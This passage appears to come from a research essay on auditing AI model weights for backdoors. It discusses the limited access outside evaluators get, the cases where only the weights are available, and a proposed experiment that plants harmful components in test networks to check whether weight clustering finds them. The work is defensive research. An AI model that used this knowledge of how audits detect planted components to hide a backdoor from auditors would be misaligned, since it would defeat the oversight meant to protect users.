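At most, an auditor could report that a named test found nothing, along with the test's detection rates, the kinds of model and backdoor that researchers tried it on, and whether it withstands an attacker who knows how it works. The report should also identify the exact weights file, because the model that users receive may differ from the one the auditor examined. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that providers sometimes replace an overloaded model with a quantised or weaker version without telling evaluators.

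### When an auditor would have only the weights

Unlike a weight-only auditor, outside auditors of the leading companies' models can usually run a model but cannot see its weights. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, most outside assessment used public access, and evaluators "rarely — if ever" received access to model internals or training data. The deeper pilot projects they knew of added things like written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards and a staff interview, but still tested models through an interface. Brundage and colleagues list privacy-preserving access to weights among the forms of access companies could provide.

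*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often have days rather than weeks, and that two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and only the highest includes full access to a model's internals.

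Companies have since promised outsiders more access. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for independence, editorial control and openness about evaluators' access. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. An auditor inside a company could still lack permission to examine the weights.

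Open-weight models are the main exception. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) contrasts the limited access that outside researchers often have with partly open releases such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can evaluate independently. But someone who can download a model can normally run it too. An auditor would have the weights without being able or willing to run the model only in fairly special cases:

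- The auditor considers the model too risky to run, perhaps because it controls software tools and a safe test environment is not available.
- The model needs more hardware than the auditor has. A weight-only method can load one matrix at a time, while running a very large model at a useful speed may take many processors.
- A company lets the auditor apply an agreed script to the weights and see a summary, but does not allow open-ended queries.
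- The release is incomplete. For example, an adapter may arrive without its base model, or a model may depend on code that the auditor does not trust.

Incomplete releases also limit the audit, because auditors must know an adapter's base model to compare it with clean adapters. Saving compute is a weaker reason to avoid running small models, since Bulut's behavioural check took only 12 passes through the base and fine-tuned models combined. A weight-only audit is therefore likely to be most useful alongside behavioural tests, for screening fine-tunes of open models or finding places to look when nobody knows the trigger.

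### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet tested whether the full clustering procedure recovers functional components in a network whose components are already known. Two kinds of network would allow this test.

One kind of test model comes from a compiler such as Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The experimenter knows which weights carry out each step of the program, so every component has a label. But the weights do not come from ordinary training, so an audit that succeeds on them might not succeed on trained models.

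The other kind is a weight-sparse transformer, which learns from data but has most of its weights forced to zero. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single MLP weights and measured where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in one sparse model and 9.6% in another, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary dense models.

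Most of a sparse model's weights would therefore have no reliable label, and the experiment could score only part of the clustering. A rule for labeling single weights also doesn't label whole neurons or groups of neurons. To label these, the experimenter could combine weights that matter in the same contexts, or use the small circuits that earlier researchers found in such models. Either way, the labels should be final before anyone runs the clustering.

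The procedure would first fold the normalisation gains into the weights. It would then extract neuron vectors and head subspaces, build the similarity graph and choose the number of clusters, all without using the labels. The experimenter should choose any settings on separate networks, because adjusting them to the test networks would make the results look too good.

Two groupings can agree on most pairs of heads by chance. If each randomly splits 144 heads into 12 groups of 12, they agree on about 86% of pairs, because most pairs are in different groups both times. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this, giving about 0 for random groupings and 1 for a perfect match. The clustering should also beat simple alternatives, such as grouping heads by layer or applying K-means to the neurons.

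The next step would be to increase overlap gradually. Let A and B be orthonormal bases of two perpendicular subspaces of the same dimension. The experimenter can replace B with:

C = cos θ A + sin θ B

Every principal angle between the subspaces that A and C span is θ, so their affinity is cos θ. Lowering θ from 90 to 73 degrees raises the affinity from 0 to 0.29, the typical value for random subspaces the size of GPT-2 small's heads. After each change, the experimenter would have to make sure the network still performs the same task, retraining the rest of it if necessary, because otherwise the labels might be wrong.

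Sparse networks need this step because they are probably an unusually easy case. Two neurons that share no input coordinates have exactly perpendicular input vectors, so many components may hardly overlap.

The experiment should increase noise on its own, and then together with overlap. It should include independent random noise and rounding, which are easy to add, as well as noise that many neurons share and interference from squeezing the same components into a smaller residual stream. The results would show how much overlap and noise the method can tolerate, whereas the theorems give only very cautious limits.

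To test the procedure as an audit, the experimenter could add one harmful component to some networks, add one harmless component of similar size with its own trigger to others, and leave the rest unchanged to measure the false-alarm rate. The analyst running the procedure should not know which networks are which.

If clustering failed on compiled networks with little overlap, there would be little reason to try it on a large language model. If it succeeded there but failed on sparse trained networks, trained components would probably not form the low-dimensional groups that the method assumes. If it worked on both, a natural next test would be the dense model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared with a sparse one of the same architecture. Only 1.5% of the dense model's sampled weights have reliable rules, so researchers would have to check most of the clusters by removing them and running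 the model.
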